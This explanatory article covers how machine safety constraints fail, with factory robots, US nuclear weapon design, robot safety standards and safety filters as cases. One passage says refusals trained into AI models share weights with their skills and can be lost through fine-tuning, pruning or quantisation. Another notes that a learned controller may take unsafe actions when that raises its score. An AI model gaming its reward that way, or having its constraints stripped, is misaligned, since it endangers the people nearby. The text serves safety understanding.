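# How Safety Constraints in Machines Fail Under Damage, Repurposing and Tampering

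## What a safety constraint is and how it can be lost

A safety constraint is a limit that people set on what a machine may do in order to prevent harm, and it applies whatever task the machine is doing. The speed governor on a lorry enforces one, and so does the circuit that keeps a lift from moving while its doors are open. Factory robots, driverless cars, some weapons and most commercial AI models also have safety constraints. These are separate from a machine's capability, which is what it is able to do. A lorry's engine may be able to push it to 130 kilometres an hour while the governor holds it at 90, and the engine keeps that power if the governor breaks.

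A machine can lose a safety constraint through damage, repurposing or tampering. Damage is the unintended loss or corruption of parts, sensors, power, memory or stored values. Repurposing gives a machine a new body, setting or job, without anyone intending to weaken its constraints. Tampering is deliberate alteration meant to remove or weaken a constraint. A flood, a factory refit and a technician's tampering can leave the same machine in much the same condition, but engineers guard against them in very different ways.

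### Safe states

An old way to guard against damage is to design a machine so that the breakage itself makes it safe. On many railways, a wire runs from the signal box to a movable arm beside the track. Pulling the wire raises the arm to "clear", and if the wire snaps, the arm's weight drops it back to "stop". The brake on a lift's motor works similarly. A spring clamps it shut and an electric current holds it open while the car travels, so a power cut stops the car. Engineers call such designs fail-safe, meaning that a failure puts the machine in its safe state, a condition in which it can do no serious harm.

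A machine's safe state is often standing still without power, but some machines are still dangerous when switched off. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, lists burst hydraulic lines as a hazard partly because the loss of pressure can bring a robot's arm down on a worker. Some robots therefore stop with the power on. Their motors hold the arm still while a monitor checks for movement, and any movement triggers a harder stop.

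Other machines, such as an airliner a few metres above the runway on an automatic landing, cannot simply stop. Designers make such systems fail-active, meaning they keep working, fully or in part, after a failure. The usual method is to install three identical units and compare their results. If one result differs from the other two, the system ignores that unit and continues with the remaining pair. If those two later differ, the comparison cannot show which is right, and the system disconnects itself.

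Fail-safe design can also cover the person operating the machine. A technician who programs a robot from within its reach holds an enabling device with three positions, and only the middle one permits motion. The robot stops if the technician lets go, for example by fainting, or squeezes hard in a panic.

Fail-safe design works best on simple equipment, because a signal wire has about one way to break and a computer has thousands. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, left out the concept of fail-safe and set numerical targets for failure instead. The commission thought the concept useful where the ways of failing are well defined and complexity is low, but its standard also had to cover elaborate programmable systems. Under that edition, which lasted until 2010, the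 best that anyone could claim for a single safety system in continuous use was one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

### A factory arm

A robot arm lifts metal castings off a conveyor and stacks them. The constraint is that the arm must stop when a person enters its area. A fence surrounds the arm except where the conveyor comes in, and a laser scanner monitors the floor there. The fence's gate has an interlock, a device that keeps a machine from running until a required condition holds, which here is that the gate is closed. OSHA describes this arrangement as normal for robots that work apart from people. For robots that share a floor with people, the US standards institute NIST described a related method in 2012. Engineers can limit the robot's speed and keep enough distance between robot and person that the two never touch while the robot is moving.

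Suppose first that the scanner fails. The result depends on how it was wired. If the scanner sends a current for as long as the floor is clear, and the controller stops the arm whenever the current ceases, then a cut cable stops the arm just as a person walking in would. If the scanner sends a current only when it detects someone, a dead scanner sends nothing, and the arm keeps swinging at full speed around anyone who enters. The constraint is then lost, and nobody may notice for weeks because the arm still stacks castings as well as before. A worse fault occurs when the scanner's electronics freeze with the output stuck at "clear", which even the first kind of wiring does not protect against.

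Now leave the scanner intact and fit a heavier tool. A brake that applies a steady torque τ to an arm turning at angular speed ω stops it, gravity aside, in time

t = Iω / τ

and through an angle

θ = Iω² / 2τ

where I is the arm's moment of inertia, a measure of how hard a turning mass is to stop. A tool of mass m at distance r from the joint adds mr² to I, so weight at the end of a long arm counts for a great deal.

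Suppose the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the engineer sets the edge of the scanner's zone one metre beyond the arm's reach, leaving 20 centimetres to spare. The new tool doubles the moment of inertia, and braking now takes 0.8 seconds. The person covers 1.44 metres before the arm stops, and is within its reach for the last 44 centimetres. The constraint is still in force, since the scanner detects the person on time and the controller orders the stop at once, but the zone is now too small for the arm's stopping time.

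Robot makers know that a robot's stopping distance depends on its speed and load. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open*, an appendix to a robot manual, has graphs for full, two-thirds and one-third speed, with the same steps for load and arm extension. ABB's *New braking distance simulator improves safety and reduces robotic cell footprint* explains that speed, payload and inertia can cause a robot to stop outside its safety zone. ABB offers software that calculates the braking distance exactly, which it says removes the need for extra safety margins and saves up to 25 per cent of the floor space. Without those margins, there is less slack if someone later fits a heavier tool and doesn't run the calculation again.

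In the last case, castings jam, and each time a worker goes through the gate to free one, the arm stops and has to be restarted. Someone fixes a short piece of wire across the contacts of the gate switch, which completes the circuit whether the gate is open or shut. The controller still checks the gate but always reads it as closed. The constraint is acting on false information, as it was with the frozen scanner, but this time because someone tampered with the switch, probably without meaning any harm. OSHA counts time pressure among the sources of robot hazards, since people in a hurry to resume work overlook safety functions.

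### Three forms of loss

The arm has now lost its constraint in three ways: the constraint dropped out, it acted on false information, or it stayed in force but no longer fitted the machine. These failures do not correspond one-to-one with damage, tampering and repurposing. A tamperer could make the constraint drop out by deleting the check from the controller's program. A refit could make the "clear" signal false if a new conveyor hid part of the floor from the scanner.

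A safety system can give false information even when no part is broken. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a robot's protective light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. Presumably dirt had interrupted the beam and the robot had stopped, as it should. Cleaning the reflector restored the beam, which falsely indicated that nobody was in danger, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker.

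How a constraint is lost determines which inspection will find the loss. A simple test, such as opening the gate to see whether the arm stops, will reveal both a constraint that has dropped out and the bridged switch. A second switch of a different type, wired separately, would reveal the bridged switch without a test, because the two switches would disagree. Neither check detects the problem with the heavier tool, because the gate and scanner still work and the arm still stops, but too late.

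OSHA suggests comparing checksums as a quick check on safety settings. A checksum is a short number that a program computes from the settings, and it changes if anybody alters them. Comparing checksums would reveal an edited speed limit, but it would miss the wire across the gate switch, which leaves the settings unchanged. It would also miss the change of tool, where the problem is that the settings stayed the same. Because of these gaps, it matters more to remeasure stopping performance at intervals and check that the safety distances still suit it, as the same manual advises, though this takes more work. OSHA also wants a separate risk assessment for each robot, even where two have identical equipment, because the path, the tool or a nearby wall may differ.

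### Order of failure

A design's order of failure is the order in which a breaking machine loses the constraint and the capability it restrains. Two designs can differ in this order even if their parts are identical. If the scanner's current means "clear", the arm goes out of service when the scanner fails, but if the current means "person", the arm keeps working unguarded.

As of May 2026, the European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command", including when the power or the network connection fails. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) from Pilz, a maker of safety equipment.

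A glossary from the equipment maker Schneider Electric defines the IEC term "safe failure" as a fault that triggers the safety function unnecessarily or makes that more likely. Engineers calculate the safe failure fraction by dividing the rate of these failures by the rate of all failures. If 90 of every 100 faults in the arm's guarding system stop the arm unnecessarily and ten leave it running unguarded, the fraction is 0.9.

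However, the 90 needless stops interrupt work, and interruptions are why people bridge gate switches. A design with an excellent order of failure under damage can therefore encourage tampering. Tampering deliberately reverses that order, because whoever fits the wire wants to keep the capability and removes only the constraint. Repurposing can reverse it by accident. Fitting the heavier tool let the arm do heavier work but also removed its constraint.

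### Constraints inside AI models

The arm's constraint is a part an engineer can identify, such as a switch, a cable or a few lines of code, but a constraint in an AI model often has no separate part. The models behind chatbots and the newer robots consist of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. The model takes in text or camera images as numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple curve-shaped function. It repeats this through many layers to produce an output, such as the next word or the next movement. During training, a program measures how far the output is from the desired one and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error (w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η the size of the step). It repeats this an enormous number of times. A constraint that developers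 train into the model, such as refusing to help make a weapon, is produced by the same process and stored in the same weights as the model's skills. Ordinary use need not change those weights. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that run on learned models, point out that new observations can change a robot's next action without changing its weights, whereas training changes the weights.

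Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, for example to teach a general model the work of one particular factory. It can shift the weights on which a constraint depends, and whether it counts as repurposing or tampering depends on the intent of the person doing it. Pruning deletes weights, usually those that seem to contribute least. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits. Going from 16 bits to four reduces the number of possible values from 65,536 to 16, so the model takes up a quarter of the memory and nearly every weight moves slightly, to the closest value still available. Engineers prune and quantise models to fit them onto the small computers inside phones and robots, and then check whether they still do their job. Gao and colleagues report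 that making a robot's model smaller or faster can degrade the quality of its movements without changing its rate of success at the task. A constraint could also be lost without changing the success rate.

### Four views and three questions

People who work on these problems disagree about where to put a constraint so that it lasts. Some think the machine should stop working before its constraint does. Others would put the constraint in a separate device that is simpler than the machine it restrains. Others would train the machine to understand the constraint, so that the machine can apply it in situations nobody listed. Still others do not trust any of this hardware and software very far and would rely on people, access control and the law for safety.

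They disagree about whether a damaged machine always has a safe state to fall back on, whether a constraint carries over when the machine gets a new body or a new job, and whether any constraint can hold against the machine's owner, who has the key to the control cabinet and, for an open-weight model, a copy of the weights.

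## First view: the machine should stop working before its constraint does

Enough damage will destroy any constraint. A hot fire ruins a gate switch, a scanner and a computer alike, so safety depends heavily on what the machine can still do once its constraint fails. Engineers who hold the first view design the machine to lose its dangerous capability before that happens, much as Isaac Asimov's fictional robots break down before their built-in laws do.

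The best-developed real example is the American method for keeping nuclear weapons from detonating in accidents. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, developed it from the late 1960s onwards. The constraint is that a weapon must not detonate unless the president has authorised it. The capability is detonation, which the armed forces want available at short notice for 30 years or more. During that time, people store, service and transport the weapon, and occasionally crash while carrying it.

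### Removable cores and sealed weapons

In early American bombs the nuclear material was a separate capsule, which the crew usually inserted in flight. As long as the capsule was out, the aircraft could crash and the bomb's conventional explosive could blow up without any risk of a nuclear explosion. R. N. Brodie, who reviewed the weapons safety programme for Sandia in 1987, called this kind of safety "visible and almost absolute", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. Accidents tested it often. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver, counts five accidents in 1950 and more than 30 accidents and incidents over the next ten years.

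But the nuclear material in capsules was hard to keep track of and exposed workers to radiation, as Wolfgang (2012) mentions in another Sandia paper, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*. Nor could anyone insert a capsule into a warhead on a missile in flight. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the nuclear material into the weapon at the factory. A sealed weapon was always ready, and its safety now depended on switches and sensors that kept electrical energy away from the parts that could set it off.

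Senior officers trusted these devices. In documents published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1958 called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor" and pointed to four separate control mechanisms. A briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". A Sandia study a year later was less optimistic, treating safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the weapons had to be ready for use.

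### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed in flight near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two hydrogen bombs on board. Each could have exploded with about 260 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb landed almost undamaged. The breakup and the fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a switch in the "safe" position, stopped the firing signal. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He also doubted the switch's reliability. As Weaver recounts, Jones knew of flights on which the same kind of switch had moved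 to the armed position through a fault or a crew member's mistake.

The other bomb fell without a parachute and broke apart. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to detonate. Since the parachute had not opened, an earlier step in the arming sequence had not happened either, and the National Security Archive judges that this bomb was not close to going off. An engineer would want any blow that removes a constraint to also break a part the machine needs, as this one did, but here it happened by luck.

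The sensors had failed to protect the first bomb because a bomb falls in much the same way whether a crew drops it or the aircraft breaks up around it. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, draws this lesson from Goldsboro and another from an accident at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana. In December 1964, a bomber there slid off an icy taxiway and caught fire, exposing the five weapons on board to extreme cold and then intense heat. Donnell concludes that designers should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in the same accident, and in the worst possible order.

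### The Walske criteria

Two more bombers crashed, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and scattered radioactive material over the surroundings. The day after the Thule crash the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits on the probability that a weapon would detonate before anyone had begun to arm it:

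- In normal environments, meaning the storage, transport and handling that a weapon must survive in working order, the limit is 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike, after which nobody expects the weapon to work reliably, the limit is 1 in a million per accident.

A detonation here means a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT. Walske's limit is per accident, so it applies to the chance of detonation once an accident has already happened. Weaver explains that some agencies had previously multiplied in the chance of the accident itself, and that it was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, or one year or a lifetime. Suppose a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a crash, and would detonate in one of every 1,000 crashes. Multiplying the two chances gives a risk of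 1 in a million, which would appear to meet the limit. But the chance of detonation per crash is 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the limit.

Weaver describes a more permissive Defense Department study from the 1950s, which assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It suggested a maximum of one in 125 a year for atomic bombs and one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs. Walske's two limits still appear in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order that took effect in August 2026.

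### Burned circuit boards

Sandia set up a safety department at about the time of Walske's letter, and its engineers began to burn and crush weapon parts to see what happened. Until then designers had assumed, without checking, that a damaged weapon would stop working before its safety constraints failed, because soldered joints would come apart in a fire and a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud.

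The tests proved them wrong. Fire and crushing could join circuits as well as break them. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact could force a switch shut. Some short circuits caused further faults and left the weapon more dangerous than before.

The engineers collected the charred parts and showed them to visiting officials in what was called the "Burned-Board Briefing". According to the National Security Archive (2022), which draws on a history by the former Sandia safety manager William Stevens, some defence officials "reacted so angrily" that Stevens thought their comments defied reason. In 1974 Sandia's vice president Glenn Fowler wrote to the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or refitted, but the government mostly delayed. Officials argued that no weapon had ever detonated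 by accident, so there was time for more studies.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia's engineers wanted a weapon that would be safe in any accident, including one nobody had imagined, but they could not test every possible crash. Donnell explains that the task is manageable if there is some level of damage beyond which the weapon cannot work at all, because the designer only has to keep it safe up to that level. The details of the crash then matter much less than the order in which a few parts fail. The resulting method, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, has three principles, and the second and third each address a gap left by the one before.

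*Isolation* means putting the parts needed for a detonation behind a barrier that keeps out any energy that could set them off, especially electrical energy. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) describes how designers can work out what needs a barrier. They start with the simplest assembly that could do harm and ask what kinds of energy could set it off and where that energy might come from. Then they add the next part and ask again, until they have the whole weapon.

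A complete barrier would also block the president's order, so it needs an opening. A switch called a strong link controls that opening. It blocks energy until it receives one particular signal, and it is sturdy enough to keep doing so through severe heat, shock and high voltage.

*Incompatibility* means that signal must be unlike anything an accident could produce. Wolfgang's example is that a designer should not choose 440-volt, three-phase current, because commercial power lines commonly carry it and a crashed lorry might bring one down. The signal that shows human intent is a complicated pattern that is not stored in the weapon, so a person has to supply it. Goldsboro showed that a falling wreck can imitate a bombing run, but a wreck is very unlikely to produce such a long and arbitrary pattern.

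*Inoperability* deals with fires in which even a strong link would fail. Accidents often involve jet fuel or rocket propellant, which burn hot enough to weaken the toughest alloys. Designers therefore take a part the weapon needs to detonate and make it deliberately vulnerable to heat. This part, called the weak link, fails permanently at a temperature well below the one that threatens the strong links and the barrier.

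The reason for this order is easiest to see by following a single fire. Let t<sub>W</sub> be the moment when the weak link fails and t<sub>S</sub> the moment when the strong links or the barrier can no longer keep energy out. Before t<sub>S</sub> the weapon is safe because it is isolated. After t<sub>W</sub> it is safe because it cannot work. If the weak link fails first, so that

t<sub>W</sub> < t<sub>S</sub>

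then these two periods overlap and the weapon is safe throughout. If the strong links fail first, there is a gap between t<sub>S</sub> and t<sub>W</sub> in which a working weapon has nothing to protect it from stray energy. Sandia's engineers call this the thermal race, and Wolfgang likens it to a race between a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar to see which melts first.

The weak link has to fail before the strong link in every fire, whether the fire is slow or fierce and whichever side it comes from. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, recommends placing the two links side by side so that both go through the same fire. The weak link's failure also has to be permanent, because otherwise the weapon might work again once it cooled while its damaged locks did not. The failure depends on a property of the material, such as its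 melting point, which a crash cannot switch off. Brewer contrasts an air bag, which protects a driver only if something triggers it, with a physical barrier, which protects by staying in place, and weapon designers prefer the second kind of protection.

Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube, often red, in a ceiling sprinkler. The tube must melt early in a fire, long before the heat damages the steel head around it, to let the water flow. Although the tube's failure starts the sprinkler and the weak link's failure permanently disables the weapon, in both cases a designer decided years in advance which part would fail first, and the design needs no sensor or computer to carry out that decision during the fire.

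In a factory robot arm, the method would route the motors' power through a part that melts well before the guarding circuits overheat. A fire would ruin the arm, but the arm could not swing unguarded at any point during the fire.

### The arithmetic of independence

Nobody can establish a probability of 1 in a million by testing. If a part fails dangerously with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For p = 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to one half after 693 tests. Brewer therefore says that it takes about 700 tests without a failure to reach even 50 per cent confidence that one layer of protection meets a 1 in 1,000 target, and only for one set of conditions. For 1 in a million, the same calculation gives about 693,000 tests. Many of them would destroy the part, and the country will never build that many weapons.

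Sandia's designers instead combine layers that are each good to 1 in 1,000. A weapon usually has two layers meant to survive accidents and a third for normal conditions. If the two accident layers fail independently, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

and the third layer brings the figure for normal conditions to 1 in a billion.

The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one layer gives no information about whether the other has failed. Suppose that 5 per cent of one layer's failures come from a cause that also defeats the other. The chance of losing both is then

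0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 5 in 100,000, some 50 times worse than before. Nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. Making the unshared failures ten times rarer would leave the total almost where it was. For the shared failures alone to stay within 1 in a million, they would have to make up no more than a tenth of 1 per cent of each layer's failures.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, gives the example of a maintenance worker who follows a faulty procedure and leaves three identical valves open. Lightning can also cause several failures at once, by shorting one part, melting another and driving a third into an unsafe position. At Goldsboro, if four mechanisms each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing independently, the odds of all four failing would have been one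 in a trillion, but a single aircraft breakup defeated three of them.

Fire is an obvious shared cause of failure for a pair of strong links, since a hot enough fire will weaken both. Wolfgang accepts that in a long fire neither strong link can still count as good to 1 in 1,000, so the weak link alone has to provide the full 1 in a million. The method has a considerable strength here, because the heat that defeats both strong links has already disabled the weapon.

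For other shared causes of failure, designers rely on differences between the layers, such as different materials, locations, kinds of energy or design teams. Brewer also proposes imagining a change to the signal that opens one of the safety features and asking whether the other would need changing too. If it would, the two may depend on each other.

Such checks end in a judgement, because showing statistically that events are independent takes many observations, and there are hardly any of nuclear weapons in fires. Brewer warns analysts not to rely on independence without a solid technical reason. According to him, Sandia "asserts" that a weapon meets the Walske criteria, drawing on basic physics, limited testing, quality control and expert opinion. A separate group of assessors, with its own budget and managers, can dispute any part of the assertion.

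Past accidents are weak evidence for the method. Wolfgang counts 32 in American history without a nuclear detonation, but if every accident had carried a 9 per cent chance of detonation, a run of 32 without one would still happen about one time in 20. The record by itself therefore rules out only very large risks, and it is weaker still because in several of those accidents the bomb had no capsule in it. The case for the method rests on the physics of the weak link and on the burned-board tests.

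### The always/never problem

The military wants a nuclear weapon always to work when the president orders it and never to detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule. The two requirements conflict because every strong link or weak link is one more part that has to work when the weapon is used. If a designer adds three such parts and each works 999 times out of 1,000, about three in every 1,000 weapons that would otherwise have detonated will fail.

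Officers raised this objection from the beginning. In the late 1950s Sandia's engineers wanted to give missile warheads sensors that would allow arming only in flight, and the Army answered that an extra switch would hurt reliability. Air Force officers also objected to the engineers' name for the sensors, "goofproofers", replying that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bomber force, asked in 1959 for "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and a quick reaction on the other.

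The argument and the cost of refitting slowed adoption of the new method, so it entered the stockpile mostly as new weapons replaced old ones. In 1990 only half of the stockpile had it. At the end of that year, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney permanently banned one type of nuclear missile from bombers on peacetime alert, after safety concerns about its warhead had reached Congress and the *Washington Post*.

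The engineers reply that "always" and "never" mostly apply in different conditions. The military needs the weapon to work after ordinary storage, transport and flight. After a crash or a fire, it no longer expects the weapon to work, and only "never" applies. A weak link that withstands all ordinary conditions and fails just beyond them should therefore reduce reliability only slightly when the weapon is needed. Brewer adds that designers can ensure that the failures that would make a weapon a dud have different causes from those that would make it unsafe, which can also lead to simpler designs.

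This is a good answer for crashes but a less complete one for the strong links, which still have to open when the weapon is meant to be used. The Department of Defense acknowledges that safety features compete with performance and that not every warhead has all of them. Some warheads lack the explosive that best resists shock and heat because it is heavier and bulkier.

The reply also depends heavily on what a nuclear weapon is for. Nobody wants to use a weapon that has been through a fire, so disabling it loses only the weapon. By contrast, a fire engine's pump or a hospital's emergency generator is most useful when things are going wrong around it. Designing those machines to fail readily in an emergency would give up "always" just when it matters.

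### Machines that are harmless when dead

The method requires a machine that can do no serious harm once it has stopped working, and even a nuclear weapon does not fully meet this condition. At Palomares the conventional explosive in at least two of the bombs went off, and crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Near Thule fire destroyed four bombs, and crews removed about 6,700 cubic metres of contaminated ice, snow and water. An explosion or a fire can scatter plutonium even when the weapon's circuits are dead, so a weak link does not prevent it. Designers have to deal with that hazard separately, by using a less sensitive explosive or by surrounding the plutonium with a barrier that contains it when it melts.

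A weak link also doesn't protect against a person who wants the weapon to work and takes care to keep it intact. The Department of Energy treats that as a separate problem, and weapons have code locks to address it. An AI developer who leaves a dangerous capability out of a model is trying to solve a similar problem.

Detonation is unusually easy to prevent because it requires many parts to work together, and losing one is enough to stop it. Much of the harm that other machines do can happen even when none of their parts work. If a weak link disabled a hydraulic robot arm or an airliner about to land, it would cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

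## Second view: the constraint should sit in a separate, simpler device

A nuclear weapon can safely stop working for good after a crash, but a factory needs its robots to keep running, and an aircraft has to stay in the air. For machines that must keep working, safety engineers and control theorists prefer to leave the main controller in place and add a second, much simpler device that only enforces the constraint. This device can overrule the controller.

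The argument for a separate, simpler device starts from the limits of testing. Commercial aviation sets its threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). Testing cannot establish a rate that low for aircraft or for nuclear weapons, so engineers have to show from the design that a system is safe. They can do this for a short program with a few rules, but rarely for a neural network with millions of weights.

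A safety device is easier to check than the main controller because it doesn't have to do the machine's job well. A device that stops a robot arm at a boundary doesn't need to work out how castings should be stacked. It gets no harder to check as the main controller grows more complex, and a company can replace the controller without checking the device again. Hobbs and colleagues still want engineers to have some confidence in the main controller, since the device only adds to it.

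### Guards, interlocks and stops

The simplest safety devices are a fence and a gate interlock like those around the factory arm, which work whatever the arm's program does. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software for protection that hardware interlocks had provided in earlier models, and it gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

Most stops are fail-safe and work by cutting the power. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, explains how they can still fail. A hydraulic valve that must close in an emergency may stay open for months while fine dirt settles in the gap around its moving part. In air-powered valves, oil can make the seals swell. Either problem may make the valve stick when it needs to move. The guide recommends a return spring much stronger than the valve normally needs and operating the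 valve regularly, for example at least every eight hours.

Cutting the power can drop a raised load, so ISO 13849-1, the standard for machine controls, proposes separate safety functions for when power is available and when it is not. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) gives the example of a valve, mounted directly on a lifting cylinder, that traps the fluid inside if the pressure fails.

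Many machines now run their safety program and their ordinary program on the same equipment. DGUV's guide allows this if safety signals always take priority, and it forbids linking the two programs with a logical OR. If a robot arm moved whenever either the safety program permitted it or the stacking program requested it, the stacking program could start the arm with a person inside the fence. With an AND, the arm moves only if both conditions hold.

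### What a single fault may do

The parts of a safety device can break too. ISO 13849-1 sorts designs into five categories, largely by how a fault affects them. The table applies DGUV's summary of the categories to a robot arm that must stop when someone enters its area.

| Category | How the design achieves safety | What happens after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| B | Parts that can withstand the expected conditions | The arm may no longer stop |
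| 1 | Parts and methods with a good record in safety work | The arm may no longer stop, but this is less likely than in B |
| 2 | Automatic tests at intervals | The arm may fail to stop until the next test finds the fault |
| 3 | Usually two circuits, each able to stop the arm | The arm still stops, but some faults go unnoticed and can add up |
| 4 | Two circuits with thorough testing | The arm still stops, and faults cannot add up unnoticed until it fails |

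In a category 3 design, two circuits run from the scanner to the motors, and either can cut the power. If a contact in one welds shut, the other still stops the arm. Because the arm still stops, the fault may go unnoticed, and a contact in the other circuit may weld shut a year later. A category 4 design has to detect the first fault by the next time someone enters, or keep working despite accumulated faults.

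A Category 2 system has one working circuit and a device that tests it. The 2023 edition of the standard requires tests at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or a test at the moment of need that is quick enough to prevent harm. On average, a fault occurs half a test interval before the next test. If someone enters the area once every 100 intervals, the chance that they enter between the fault and the next test is about 1 in 200.

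As with nuclear weapons, a second circuit helps little if the same cause breaks both, so the standard requires measures against shared causes of failure from category 2 upwards. It also grades the whole safety function from *a* to *e* by how often it fails dangerously. Performance level *d* means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years.

Until 2025 the standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, required level *d* and category 3 for robots of every size. According to the chip maker Texas Instruments (2022), this meant that no single fault could remove a safety function, and that after a fault the robot had to stay in a safe state until someone corrected the fault.

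The 2025 edition largely drops this blanket rule, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the standards committees. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, from a German body that works on safety standards, explains that applications of the same type can carry very different risks. The new edition gives each safety function its own default level. A stop triggered by a guard or scanner needs level *d*, but the emergency stop button needs only level *c*, presumably because it backs up other protection. The designer of an installation can choose a different level after a more detailed risk assessment. Small, weak robots usually need only level *b*. KAN reports that the final draft defined these as robots with no more than 10 kilograms of moving mass, 50 newtons of force and a speed of 250 millimetres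 a second.

The new edition may also weaken the single-fault rule. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the robot-control maker KEBA, lists three ways to meet the minimum. One requires only a safety grade and a maximum rate of dangerous failure, about one in 260 years. KEBA asks whether this will lead to robots with a single safety circuit. Such a robot could meet the failure-rate limit and still lose its protection to one fault.

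On 7 September 2026 the European Union recognised the new edition, so a robot that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements the edition covers. But the standard applies only in industry. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes military, medical, service and consumer robots. ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses AI, and it does not accept complex components as "well-tried". An engineer who wants to use a learned controller therefore has good reason to keep it out of the safety device.

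### The Simplex design

Guards and stops can only halt a machine, but in the Simplex design, a simple, trusted controller takes over from the advanced one when danger is near and gives control back afterwards.

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and in under ten seconds the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the air force had installed less than two years before, then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The "advanced controller" in this case was a human being, and the method works the same way when it is an AI model.

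A Simplex design has a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. At each moment the monitor calculates where the requested command would take the machine next, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. If the manoeuvre would end safely, the command goes through. If not, the switch hands control to the backup. As long as the simulation is accurate, the machine only enters positions from which the backup can bring it to safety.

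The monitor has to exclude every situation in which a collision has become unavoidable, as well as the collision itself. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that has not yet hit a wall but is two feet from it at 100 miles an hour. The backup manoeuvre can end in a standstill or, for an aeroplane, in a circle over safe ground. An unverified program can plan the manoeuvre, as long as the monitor checks each plan and the machine can fall back on the last one that passed.

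A backup that takes over too readily interferes with the operator. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew toward the ground and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used their choices to design a system that intervenes with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, later than an alert pilot would. One pilot warned that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and gave pilots an off switch.

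These priorities also determine what the system does when a part fails. It does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a failed navigation sensor might make it roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. The pilot can still fly the aircraft, but without the protection. The European rule for factory machines, which can usually stop safely, is the reverse.

### Shields for learned controllers

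Many newer robots learn to move by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the ones that score well. Mistakes made while learning are dangerous in a real machine, so researchers can put a safety device, often called a shield, between the learner and the motors during training. The shield replaces any unsafe action before the motors carry it out.

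A shield can stay in place after training, and may need to, because a controller that has always had one may never have experienced the results of an unsafe command and so may not have learned to avoid such commands. Some designers also deduct points from the controller's score for unsafe actions, but the controller may still take an unsafe action if doing so raises its total score.

### Control barrier functions

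A Simplex switch acts abruptly. It can jolt passengers and wear out brakes, and near the boundary it may flick back and forth between controllers. A safety filter, which checks every command and changes only those that would break a limit, can act more smoothly. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, which assigns a number h(x) to every state x of the machine, meaning its position, speed and so on. Safe states have h(x) ≥ 0. The filter allows only those commands u for which

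dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)
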